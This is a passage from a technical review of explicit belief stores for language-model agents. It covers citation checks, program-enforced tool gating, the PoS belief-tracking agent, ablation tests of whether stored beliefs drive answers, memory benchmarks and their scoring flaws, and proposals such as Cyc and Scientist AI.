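**Requiring a stored belief behind each claim** means the model must attach an entry's identifier to every factual sentence. A program can then reject sentences that cite nothing or cite a withdrawn entry. Checking whether the entry supports the sentence takes a classifier or another model, because the identifier alone doesn't show this. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, imposed a similar rule on four small models, which had to cite one of five passages after each sentence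 or answer "I don't know". Each model declined between 15% and 52% of the questions. Some of these refusals were presumably right, because a search doesn't always find a passage with the answer.

**Checking the draft** catches some mistakes that the prompt fails to prevent. TellOnce turns a user's correction into a rule with a scope and exceptions, then prepares a check for it. A short program checks simple rules, and a language model checks the others. Before TellOnce activates a check, it generates test examples, and a separate model call labels them without seeing the expected labels. If the two sets of labels differ, TellOnce keeps the rule only as guidance. During a task, the system can block an action or send a reply back for revision.

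Zhou and colleagues tested this on new tasks after simulated users had corrected the agents on earlier ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol, agents using Mem0 violated 93.0% of the preferences in a benchmark called ClawArena, compared with 39.2% for agents using TellOnce. On travel planning, the rates were 47.5% with Mem0 and 12.6% with TellOnce. Task scores hardly changed. TellOnce is still far from guaranteeing that agents follow preferences, partly because it limits the number of revisions and then only records what is still wrong.

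*MemoSync* (2026) describes an audit that runs after the agent has finished. The audit reports whether each memory in the prompt was violated, shaped the work, had no visible effect or didn't apply. It can catch violations of memories that the agent never cited. In one example, the agent charged 12.5 although a memory required amounts in whole cents. The audit runs too late to stop a launch, but it would show the company which entries its model tends to ignore.

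**Letting a program decide** gives the strongest guarantee. The assistant's release tool could run only if the store currently supports the belief that the company may launch the app, whatever the model's conclusion. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a system that turns a written policy into such checks. A language model proposes the rules, and an ordinary program looks for defects in them. While the agent works, a program allows or blocks each tool call using only facts from tool results and the user's messages, not the model's own claims.

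The share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in a simulated airline's customer service and from 30.8% to 6.9% in a simulated shop. Each decision took microseconds, whereas having a language model check every such call lengthened the airline runs by 74%. The airline agent also made far fewer data-changing calls, 116 instead of 353, yet became more likely to complete the same task on every one of several attempts.

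Writing the rules was harder than enforcing them. The defect check repaired or rejected 37% of the model's proposed airline rules and 13% of its shop rules. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action, and the model turned it into a rule that also blocked the look-ups needed for authentication. Yu and colleagues replayed old transcripts and found another rule that had no structural defect but blocked 95.9% of the calls in runs that had succeeded without it. On 16 ordinary banking tasks, success was 70.8% with the rules and 79.2% without them, although a difference this size could be due to chance.

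Such a program enforces a false belief as strictly as a true one. It also covers only actions that go through the tool, so the model could still tell a colleague in conversation that the launch is fine. A reasonable design would use a program for irreversible steps such as selling M, and prompts and draft checks for ordinary advice.

### PoS: an agent that works from its beliefs

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, went further and made the belief record the main thing the agent reads. Their system, PoS (Progression of States), appeared in October 2026. At each step the agent chooses its action from the current record instead of a growing transcript, so there is less old text to compete with it. The record has four parts:

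Bₜ = (Wₜ, G, Δₜᴱ, Δₜᴬ).

Wₜ describes the relevant part of the world as entities, their states and the relations between them. Each state and relation has a recorded provenance and a confidence. G is the goal, Δₜᴱ holds open questions, and Δₜᴬ holds the parts of the goal that the agent hasn't yet achieved. For the licence, an open question might be whether the withdrawal covers models trained earlier, and an unmet part of the goal might be to obtain a replacement licence. PoS picks one of these gaps as the current focus and keeps that focus until the agent resolves the gap.

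After each action, the agent drafts a new version of the record. The Belief Sentinel then checks every addition and change for conflicts within the record, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for conflicts with what the agent has observed. It reports problems to the agent, which revises the draft before PoS saves it. The same language model does the drafting and the checking, so it can make the same mistake in both.

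#### Detecting an agent that is stuck

A consistent record doesn't stop an agent from going round in circles. PoS therefore looks at the last eight updates and computes three numbers:

- P is the share of open questions, or of unmet goals, that stayed unresolved throughout.
- S is the share of updates without progress.
- R measures how often the relevant part of the world state repeats.

It combines them into a health score,

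H = 1 − max[P × max(S, R)],

where the outer maximum compares open questions with unmet goals. PoS treats the agent as stuck if H is 0.25 or less. Suppose one question stays open throughout, so P = 1, and there is little repetition. If seven of the eight updates brought no progress, H is 1 − 0.875 = 0.125 and the agent is stuck. If five brought none, H is 0.375 and it carries on. Multiplying by P means that slow progress on a hard question doesn't count as failure by itself.

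For diagnosis tasks, any large enough rise or fall in the agent's confidence counts as progress. An agent whose confidence only wavers can therefore seem to make progress, which is one reason PoS also measures repetition.

When an agent is stuck, PoS identifies whether the agent's beliefs have stopped changing, are repeating in a cycle, or are changing in ways unrelated to the current gap, and adds a matching instruction. In one case, an agent investigating slow requests to an inventory service couldn't tell whether the delay came from the database or from the service's own processing. More log searches didn't help. PoS instructed it to stop repeating them and look for evidence that would separate the two explanations. The agent chose to examine processor activity, settled the question four steps after the alarm, and submitted the correct diagnosis.

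#### Results, ablations and cost

The team tested PoS on household tasks in ALFWorld (134 cases), office and data work with tools in LOCA-Bench (525), faults in software systems in RCA-100 (103) and medical diagnosis in ClinDiag (604). They compared it with using the full transcript and with four other ways of managing the transcript. The last two columns show PoS without its consistency checks and without its detection of stuck agents. The figures in the table are percentages of cases solved.

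| Model | Test | Full transcript | Best other method | PoS | No checks | No stuck detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | ALFWorld | 62.7 | 72.4 | 88.8 | 73.9 | 73.1 |
| | LOCA-Bench | 43.6 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 44.6 | 48.2 |
| | RCA-100 | 24.3 | 28.2 | 38.8 | 31.1 | 34.0 |
| | ClinDiag | 38.9 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 44.5 | 42.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | ALFWorld | 81.3 | 91.8 | 94.0 | 91.8 | 88.8 |
| | LOCA-Bench | 69.7 | 70.9 | 74.3 | 67.4 | 69.5 |
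| | RCA-100 | 36.9 | 41.7 | 51.5 | 48.5 | 46.6 |
| | ClinDiag | 49.2 | 51.8 | 54.8 | 54.5 | 50.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | ALFWorld | 93.3 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 94.8 | 92.5 |
| | LOCA-Bench | 62.9 | 65.9 | 70.9 | 62.7 | 65.7 |
| | RCA-100 | 32.0 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 47.6 | 42.7 |
| | ClinDiag | 46.9 | 46.2 | 52.2 | 51.5 | 48.5 |

PoS came first in all twelve comparisons. Some of its leads were small, such as the two-task lead on ALFWorld with GLM-5.3. The gain of 9 to 11 points on RCA-100 is more convincing because it appeared with all three models. PoS also did well on long inputs, leading the best alternative by 11 to 16 points when the descriptions in LOCA-Bench reached 256,000 tokens.

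The ablations show that writing beliefs down isn't enough. On LOCA-Bench, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 did slightly worse with an unchecked record of beliefs than with the plain transcript. On ClinDiag, the consistency checks added less than a point, and detecting stuck agents helped more. Replacing the tailored instructions with a general request to recover lowered the results on all four tests.

On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS used 1.8 million tokens per case, 5.06 times as many as the plain transcript. The agent used 21% fewer, but maintaining the record took about 700,000 tokens and the checker used about 820,000. Luo and colleagues didn't compare PoS with a simpler method that used the same number of tokens, such as making five attempts with the plain transcript and voting on the answer. Part of PoS's advantage may therefore come from the extra computation.

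A good record also doesn't give a model skills it lacks. On LOCA-Bench tasks that require changing data in other systems, the success rate stayed between 36% and 41%. In many of the wrong medical diagnoses, the agent had received the right information but didn't know enough medicine to interpret it.

A similar design has some support from forecasting. *CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, 2026) describes an agent that acts on a structured belief about causes and the likely effects of its actions. The agent ranked the right outcome first in 28.6% of its forecasts, compared with 21.3% for a baseline agent. But the test had only 24 questions, which the agents answered repeatedly as news arrived.

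### When the store contradicts what the model learned

The licence for D is a fairly easy case, because the model probably learned nothing about it in training. The model is less likely to accept a stored belief that contradicts something it learned, such as who runs a well-known company. Whether it does depends partly on the wording.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* tested how phrasing affects whether a model accepts a false statement, using 3,462 false statements, each phrased in 19 ways. A model counted as accepting a statement only if it affirmed the false version and denied the true one. On average, the most persuasive forms included commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), appeals to authority, formal language and the tone people use with children. The least persuasive included reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes the capital of France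 is London"), hedged statements and questions.

A belief-store entry that accurately records its source as a colleague's opinion will therefore influence the model less than the same claim written as a command. The weaker influence is appropriate for hearsay, but not if someone has since confirmed the claim. Having a program word each entry from its certainty and source fields would be safer than copying the original message, since the persuasive forms worked even though all the statements were false. The effect also varies between models. Unlike most of the others, Qwen3-8B accepted the false statements about 18 points more often after training to follow instructions.

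A model can also confuse what someone believes with what is true. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) told ten open models that the user believes a statement from KaBLE, a 2025 benchmark, then asked whether the user believes it. The correct answer was always yes, but the models often checked the fact instead. When the user said "I vaguely remember", the models' accuracy was 50 points higher on true statements than on false ones. With "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher on false statements. For ordinary verbs of belief such as "think", an instruction not to check the facts raised accuracy on false statements from 48.3% to 80.7%. A model using a store that contains "the sales team believes D is still free to use" needs such an instruction, or it may deny that the team believes it.

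Asking the model the same question in a fresh context, without the store, can reveal what it learned in training. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested a similar policy on models that had changed a correct answer after reading a false claim. The fresh context removes the misleading text but also any valid correction, so the model may return to an outdated answer. A disagreement between the fresh answer and the store is therefore a reason to check the source. For private or recent facts, the store should normally prevail. If a stored entry contradicts the model's consistent answer about a stable public fact, the entry is more likely to be wrong.

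### Whether the recorded reason produced the answer

Even when the answer agrees with the store, the stored belief may not have produced it. Suppose the assistant advises against the launch and cites the withdrawal notice. The model may have used the notice, or it may tend to advise against any launch and have added the notice afterwards because it fitted. The justification in the store would be correct either way, since it records why the system holds the belief, not how the model produced the answer. If a program looks up the belief and blocks the launch because of it, the belief did determine that decision.

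Khan and Bhuyan tested how models choose their citations. They had a model answer a question from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence in its answer to the end of a passage it hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot of an unrelated Batman cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

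Qwen2.5-7B moved between 9.1% and 14.8% of its citations to the altered passage on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three models that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, did about the same or slightly worse. A moved citation shows that the model chose its source by matching words, but it doesn't prove that the model had never used the original passage.

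*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats a higher, earlier estimate that models add as many as 57% of citations after the fact. Such rates are hard to compare without a control. In one version of their test, Khan and Bhuyan found that the model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time, but the rate without the added words was 100% because they had chosen passages that the model was already citing for another sentence.

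Written reasoning has the same problem. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of whether legal answers depend on the clause they name, cites a study of nine models. In that study, the answer a model had internally settled on matched its explicit answer at only 61.9% of reasoning steps. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it is consistent with the answer and replacing it with different reasoning changes what follows. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) reports RFEval's finding that rewarding models for results can reduce this faithfulness without lowering accuracy.

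#### Removing or altering a belief

One can test a stored belief directly by taking it away and asking again. *The Deterministic Horizon* defines a score for this:

score = P(answer | entry present) − P(answer | entry removed).

Suppose the assistant advises against the launch in 19 of 20 runs with the notice and in 4 of 20 without it. The score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so the notice strongly affects the advice. If the assistant still advised against the launch in 18 of 20 runs without the notice, the score would be only 0.05, and the cited reason would have little effect. When the program withdraws the notice, it must also withdraw everything derived from it. Otherwise the derived belief that the company may not sell M would stay in the prompt and keep the answer the same.

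Changing an entry is often more informative than removing it. Dokme and Heck took the internal signals at the point where the user had stated a value and replaced them with the signals for a different value. The models then produced the substituted value between 57.5% and 67.0% of the time, up from between 8.5% and 12.3%. Replacing signals elsewhere didn't reverse the models' preference, which rules out that any disturbance would have had this effect. The equivalent test for the store would be to change the notice so that it confirms the permission, and separately to change an unrelated entry as a control.

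Removing one entry at a time can miss a real cause. If the notice and the licence page both forbid commercial use, the answer may stay the same if only one is removed. Doyle raised the same objection to Gärdenfors's test for reasons. Removing related entries together as well as separately solves this problem. Entries that the answer doesn't cite can also influence it. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), the citations matched the correct sources perfectly, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations, while one cited document had little influence.

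With ten entries in the prompt and 20 runs for each condition, testing every entry separately takes 220 runs. A company could reasonably do this before selling a model, and test only a small sample of routine answers.

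## Testing whether the belief store helps

Removing a stored belief and asking again shows whether that belief affects an answer, but not whether the assistant does better with the store than with a simpler design. A score for final answers may miss the difference. In the HaluMem tests by Chen and colleagues, Zep made 47% of the required updates correctly and a rival product, Supermemory, made 16%, but they answered 55% and 54% of the questions correctly. In *MemReader* (2026), a small model trained to write memories captured 97% of the facts in the same benchmark and made 95% of the updates correctly. MemOS did worse on both measures but gave more correct answers.

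### What to measure

| Measure | What to count | In the licence example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | Required facts that the store holds correctly | The permission, the training record, the notice |
| Conflicts found | Real conflicts that the system flags | The permission and the withdrawal |
| False alarms | Compatible beliefs that it flags as conflicting | The notice and the security review |
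| Dependents withdrawn | Conclusions without support that it withdraws | The sale of M, the launch |
| Sound beliefs lost | Supported beliefs that it withdraws | The security review |
| Answers | Correct, wrong and missing answers | "May we launch?" |
| Actions | Unsafe actions, and safe ones it wrongly blocks | Launching the app |
| Cost | Tokens, outside checks and time per task | Visits to the owner's licence page |

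A useful test gives the assistant several versions of the same history. In one, D's owner withdraws permission. In another, the owner only announces a new postal address. In a third, the owner withdraws permission but a separate agreement still lets the company sell M. An assistant that ignores notices would launch after the withdrawal. One that doubts everything would hold back after the address change, a fault that STALE can't expose.

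Before the test, the testers list the beliefs that the store should accept after each message, and they check the store against this list as the messages arrive. They then ask the assistant whether the company may launch. Separately, they tell it to prepare the release, and they observe what it does. *MemCalib* (2026) cites Mem2ActBench as a test of actions. This benchmark tests whether an agent uses its memory to choose the right tool and fill in the right details.

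Several of these rates are hard to interpret alone. When Chen and colleagues padded HaluMem's conversations with irrelevant text, the share of true facts that the older Mem0 captured fell from 43% to 3%. Because it was ignoring nearly everything, the share of false remarks it ignored rose from 57% to 88%. Every system made wrong updates in fewer than 2% of cases, mainly because most systems missed more than half of the changes. Testers should therefore report each rate both as a share of all cases and as a share of the cases that reached that step.

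Testers can locate a fault by supplying one step's correct output by hand and checking whether the final result improves. For example, EvalScope, a testing toolkit, can run the LoCoMo benchmark with either the whole conversation or only the relevant evidence. If the model still answers wrongly when given only the relevant evidence, a better store won't help. Nous had this problem in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*. Its model declined to answer 154 questions about single facts, and for 92 of them the retrieved text contained at least 70% of the words in the correct answer.

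The number of cases matters most for rare, serious errors. If the assistant makes no unsafe launch in 100 independent histories, its true rate of unsafe launches could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 histories without a failure. When two systems face the same cases, only the cases where one succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. If there are ten such cases and the system with the belief store succeeds in eight, the difference could still reasonably be due to chance (p = 0.11).

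### The baselines

| Baseline | What the belief store should achieve |
|---|---|
| The whole history in the context window | Better results, or equal ones for fewer tokens |
| A plain fact memory with search | Fewer mistakes about facts that have changed |
| Last-write-wins | Better choices when the newest record is wrong |
| Re-checking everything | Far fewer checks with almost no more unsafe actions |
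| The same store with revision switched off | A gain that must come from revision |

All of them should use the same language model. Testers should also allow each baseline as many tokens as the belief store uses.

The plain model can be hard to beat. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) tested agents on histories of about 262,000 tokens in which later facts replaced earlier ones. GPT-4o-mini alone answered 45% of the simpler questions correctly, although it could keep only the latest 128,000 tokens. It scored 48% with a keyword search over the history, 18% with Mem0 and 7% with Zep. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Mem0 and Zep, which received the text in pieces eight times as long as those for the keyword search, and both products have changed since.

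Simple rules can do as well as a belief store on the cases that suit them. In Singh's 60 invented scenarios, choosing the most frequent value scored 100% when a fact stayed the same amid false remarks, matching Nous. It scored 0% when the fact had recently changed, but last-write-wins matched Nous on those cases. A test with only one of these situations would have shown no advantage for Nous over the better simple rule.

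### What the common benchmarks cover

| Benchmark | What it measures | Length of history | Main gap for a belief store |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Recall of facts from ten long conversations | 9,000–16,000 tokens | Facts rarely change |
| LongMemEval | Recall, changed facts, dates, and admitting ignorance | 115,000 or 1.5 million | The shorter version fits in a context window |
| MemoryAgentBench | Retrieval, learning from examples, understanding long texts, replacing old facts | 103,000–1.44 million | The prompt states that newer facts win |
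| LoCoMo-Plus | Applying something said earlier to a later remark | LoCoMo's conversations | No long-term belief revision |

Nguyen and colleagues observe that the most widely used benchmarks mostly check the final answer, not whether the memory is correct. They also consider it an open question how reliably memory systems update everything that depended on a withdrawn item. The dedicated tests described earlier, such as FALLOUT, cover more of this, but few systems have been tested on them.

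**LoCoMo** is a poor test of revision, as Singh found by switching revision off in Nous. On three of the ten conversations (385 questions), he replaced Nous's Bayesian updating with last-write-wins. In a separate run, he removed the part that lists every value an attribute has had. The table gives two average scores over four kinds of question, one from a language-model judge and one based on word overlap with the correct answer.

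| Version of Nous | Judge's score | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.6 | 36.8 |
| Last-write-wins instead of Bayesian updating | 72.5 | 36.3 |
| No list of earlier values | 66.6 | 35.4 |

Last-write-wins did slightly better by one score and slightly worse by the other, but there were so few questions that both differences could be due to chance. Singh gives two reasons for the similar results. Most facts in LoCoMo come up only once or don't switch back and forth, so the newest value is usually right, and Nous had no reliability figures for the claims. A good LoCoMo score is therefore not evidence that a system weighs conflicting reports well. The list of earlier values probably did help, because some questions ask for everything a person has done, such as all the subjects they have painted.

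**LongMemEval** does include facts that change. Its shorter version gives the model about 115,000 tokens per question, which most current models can read at once. In *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), Penfield Labs calls this version a test of context windows and cites results from the company Mastra, in which GPT-4o scored 60.2% with the full history and 84.2% with Mastra's compressed memory. The gap shows that a model can have the full history in its window and still fail to use it well, so the test still measures something relevant. A newer model might close the gap without any memory system.

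**MemoryAgentBench**, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, gives the agent text in pieces, as in a real conversation. It tests whether agents replace old facts by presenting a true statement and later an altered one, with instructions to prefer the later one. A system that weighs sources can therefore at best tie with last-write-wins. The harder questions require linking several facts, and none of the 2025 systems in the main comparison got more than 28% of them right. A reasoning model, o4-mini, scored 80% with a history of 6,000 tokens and 14% with 32,000, so the questions are solvable but finding the current facts in a long text is hard.

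**LoCoMo-Plus** tests whether a model applies what it remembers without being asked about it. In one example from *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a user says they want to avoid distractions before an important exam, and much later asks whether to start a popular television series. Language models wrote such pairs of remarks. The team discarded pairs with similar wording, had people check the rest, and placed the two remarks in each pair far apart in LoCoMo's conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.8% on LoCoMo but 26.1% on the new questions. The plain model again beat two memory products. GPT-4o scored 21.1% when it read the whole conversation, 17.2% with A-MEM and 15.8% with Mem0.

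### How the scoring changes the result

Singh scored the same Nous answers to all 1,540 LoCoMo questions in two ways. They averaged 32.5 by word overlap and 60.0 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Comparing one system's judge score with another's overlap score would therefore show a large advantage even if the two systems answered equally well.

Word overlap combines precision P, the share of the answer's words that appear in the key, with recall R, the share of the key's words that appear in the answer:

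F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the question is when the assistant read the notice, and the key is "10 March". The correct answer "It read that notice on 10 March" has seven words, two of them in the key, so precision is 2/7, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.44. The wrong answer "11 March" scores higher, at 0.50, because one of its two words is in the key. Explaining an answer also lowers its score, because the explanation adds words that aren't in the key. Li and colleagues found that scores of this kind peak when answers are about as long as the key, which averages five tokens in LoCoMo.

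A judge can recognise a correct answer in different words, but may also give too much credit. The two scores for Nous differed most on open-ended questions, where the judge gave 62.5 and the overlap score was 10.5. Singh argues that the judge must have credited unsupported answers, since the retrieved text contained only 47.5% of the words in the answer keys. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the text could support an answer in other words and some of these questions call for general knowledge.

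Penfield Labs tested the judge using the model and prompts from published evaluations. For every question, it generated a wrong answer on the right topic. The judge accepted 62.8% of the vague answers, which named the topic but missed every specific detail. It rejected about 89% of the answers with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date. The widely quoted figure of 63% therefore applies only to vague answers, which a weak memory system produces when it finds the right conversation but not the fact.

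The audit also found 99 errors in the answer key, 6.4% of its answers. One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and a caption describes a red sports car. Another dates an event to a Sunday, although a speaker said it happened "last Saturday". Li and colleagues appear to have found the same mistake. Two human graders followed the key and marked "Saturday" wrong, while a Gemini judge marked it right based on the conversation.

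Penfield works on its own memory system, so it has an interest in discrediting rivals' scores, but it published its error list and scripts for anyone to check. Its claim that score differences below 63% can't be interpreted is too strong. The share of vague wrong answers that a judge accepts isn't a margin of error, since real systems also give specific answers. Errors in the answer key may also affect all systems about equally. Leniency towards vague answers is more harmful because it favours some systems over others. In *Proposal*, Penfield adds that 56% of comparisons between systems within a category are indistinguishable from noise.

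The best way to test a belief store is to ask questions that a program can grade, such as whether the company may launch and the date its permission ended. If a test needs a judge, testers should first give the judge planted wrong answers, both specific and vague, and report how many it accepts. They should also publish the prompts, the models, the number of runs and the spread of the results.

### Kumiho's benchmark scores

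Park reports that Kumiho answered 374 of the 401 new LoCoMo-Plus questions correctly, or 93.3%. According to Park, the benchmark's creators reran the test and privately reported a result in the mid-80s. Even the lower figure is far above every score Li and colleagues published.

Kumiho's lead on LoCoMo-Plus is larger than Park's comparison suggests. He lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 45.7%, but that is the drop in its score from LoCoMo to LoCoMo-Plus. Its LoCoMo-Plus score was 26.1%, and he makes the same mistake with the other baselines in his table. On standard LoCoMo, Park overstates Kumiho's standing. He calls its word-overlap score of 0.447 the highest reported, but the scores he lists for Memobase average 0.461 when weighted by the number of questions of each kind.

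The size of Kumiho's lead on LoCoMo-Plus is still uncertain because Park didn't rerun the baselines and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Li and colleagues checked a different judge, Gemini, against people and found agreement of 0.80 to 0.82, compared with 0.90 between two people.

The high score also isn't evidence for Kumiho's formal revision rules. Li and colleagues state that their benchmark doesn't model long-term belief revision, and Park accepts that standard LoCoMo doesn't test it either. He credits much of the gain to prospective indexing. When Kumiho stores a conversation, a language model writes three to five imagined future situations in which the memory might matter, and later searches cover those too. After a conversation about lactose intolerance, for example, it might imagine the person studying restaurant menus before a date. An earlier run, which lacked this technique and two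 other additions, scored 61.6% on 200 questions. The later run included all three and used all 401 questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much each addition contributed. Park also warns that language models wrote the benchmark's questions, so the questions may suit situations that similar models imagine.

#### Whether a clean store prevents fabrication

Kumiho refused to answer 97.5% of LoCoMo's 446 trick questions, which ask about things that never came up in the conversations. Park attributes this to the store holding no fabricated information, so that "there is nothing for the model to hallucinate from".

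The score doesn't establish that, because a program counted refusals by looking for set phrases, and a system that refused every question would score 100%. The score needs to be read alongside the share of answerable questions that Kumiho refuses. The store also contains more than what people said. A language model writes its summaries, and the scene with the restaurant menus is invented, though useful for search.

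Kumiho's failures on LoCoMo-Plus are the clearest evidence against the claim. In 6 of the 27 wrong answers, the search found nothing relevant. In the other 21, it retrieved the right memory, but the answering model didn't use it or made something up. For example, one memory recorded that Joanna had given up sugar because it made her sluggish. When a later message mentioned enjoying new desserts, the model's answer noted that she had given up sugar but included an invented recipe for dairy-free ice cream, in keeping with the cheerful tone. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o as the answering model raised the overall score from about 88% to 93.3%, with the same memories retrieved.

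## Deciding whether to build one: the arguments for and against

A better answering model alone raised Kumiho's score, so a company might gain more by waiting for a better model or training one than by building a belief store.

### The argument for explicit beliefs

The case for a store has three premises:

1. Facts that matter to a task change while the system is working on it.
2. A plain model keeps no list of reasons that a program could follow when one of them fails.
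3. People need to inspect and correct what the system acts on without retraining it.

The conclusion is that the system should hold its beliefs and reasons explicitly.

The first premise is true of licences and security keys, but mostly false of arithmetic or ancient history. The second is true of the weights. A context window may contain reasons, but only as text that the model has to notice. Agents don't seem to make up for this by themselves. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes runs in which a research agent relied on planning alone. The agent always followed a hypothesis with a test, and 61% of the steps after a test led to evidence. It then returned to further hypotheses or tests without ever stating a belief and updating it.

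The same study illustrates the third premise. When an agent did record a probability for each hypothesis, the hypotheses that started high seem to have survived. Either the agent had judged them well or it hadn't tested them hard enough. The record isn't enough to tell which, but nobody could have noticed the pattern without it.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A company could instead keep dated copies of every document for people to inspect, and recheck everything before each launch. The argument needs a fourth premise, that no simpler method works well enough. Most of the objections are to that premise, and whether it is true depends on the task.

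### Who has proposed it, and what exists

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) list 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI needs. Several describe a belief store. The system should be able to trace every fact behind an answer to its source and revise its conclusions when new information arrives. For some uses, it should also tell people when it withdraws an answer it gave them.

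Their model is Cyc, a knowledge base that Doug Lenat's team had been writing by hand, in formal logic, for four decades. By 2023 it contained tens of millions of statements, nearly all of them true only by default, and about 10,000 named contexts. Statements in different contexts don't conflict, so Jedi can exist in Cyc's *Star Wars* context but not in its real-world context. When arguments within a context disagree, Cyc compares them. Suppose most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc prefers the more specific argument and concludes that he probably speaks mainly Basque at home.

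People have used Cyc in real projects, but Lenat and Marcus give examples of its reasoning rather than test scores. When they wrote, joining it to a language model was still mostly a plan. The Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object into Cyc's logic, and in the translation, the date was touching the object. A current model would probably do much better.

Scientist AI is a proposal, motivated mainly by safety, from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) described the idea, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out a formal version. The central distinction is between "someone claimed X is true" and "X is true", as LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains.

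In the licence example, the system would record the notice as a claim by its sender. A component called the Explainer would then propose hidden facts that might explain why the notice exists, and these would have to include "the owner has withdrawn permission". A neural network called the Predictor would estimate the probability of each proposed fact and use these estimates to answer the question about selling M. Unlike a belief store, the Predictor computes its probabilities when someone asks and keeps nothing between questions, so it has no entry that a program could withdraw.

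Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 10, the chance would be at most one in 100,000. They argue that both numbers are small but haven't measured them. They also give only requirements, without a finished algorithm, for the step that turns ordinary text into claims and facts. LawZero (2026), the nonprofit behind the project, announced in late July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate the core components at scale. So there is no evidence yet on how well Scientist AI handles changing facts.

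*Beyond Prediction* (Wright, 2025) proposes a language model that makes "propositional commitments". When the model asserts a statement, it also commits to whatever follows from it, and it must be able to produce a justification. The design combines a belief base, a graph of justifications, AGM revision and a blockchain, which is a shared record that nobody can secretly alter. The paper gives definitions and pseudocode but no experiments.

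Some of its problems are apparent from the design alone. The routine that checks for contradictions compares beliefs two at a time, so it can miss a conflict among three beliefs unless the program has already derived all their consequences. Wright also requires complete consistency among beliefs that need only pass a confidence threshold somewhere above 95%, which raises the preface paradox.

### "The same fallible model fills and reads the store"

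In most designs a language model extracts the beliefs, proposes the links, judges the conflicts and reads the result. If it can't be trusted to answer a question, it may not be reliable at these tasks either. The extraction errors in HaluMem show that this is a real problem. Nguyen and colleagues add that when a system builds summaries on faulty facts, links to the original evidence make correction possible but don't guarantee it.

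The reply is that the model's jobs aren't equally hard. As Tether showed, a model can record a dependency while it is in view and leave an ordinary program to follow it later. *Position* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for a group of language models. A coordinating program keeps a probability for each hypothesis h,

rₜ(h) = p(H = h | D₁, …, Dₜ),

and treats each model's message Dₜ as a noisy observation. The models themselves needn't reason correctly about probability. Someone still has to estimate how reliable each message is, though, which was also the weak point of Nous.

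An explicit reason can also be checked against outside evidence, without relying on the system's own confidence. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc received statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases, many of them spurious. For each link, it searched for a chain of causes, such as a mutation that affects a protein which, several steps later, interferes with the bones. These chains usually led to further predictions, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patient database. Lenat and Marcus don't report how many links passed this check.

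The part of the objection about reading is harder to answer. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the value a memory could have from the value its reader gets from it. In the paper's example, two facts A and B are each true with probability 1/2, and a joint release may go ahead only if both are true. An agent loses 1/4 for each fact it gets wrong and 1/2 for being wrong about the release.

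| What the memory contains | Lowest possible expected loss | Expected loss of a rigid reader |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| A | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

The rigid reader treats nothing as true whenever either fact is missing. Storing A could reduce the loss by 1/8, but it doesn't reduce it for this reader. Accurate entries alone therefore don't justify a store, and a company has to test the store with the model that will read it.

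### "Hand-built knowledge loses to general learning"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that building human knowledge into a program helps at first, but that search and learning work better in the long run because they can use ever more computing power. He based this on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

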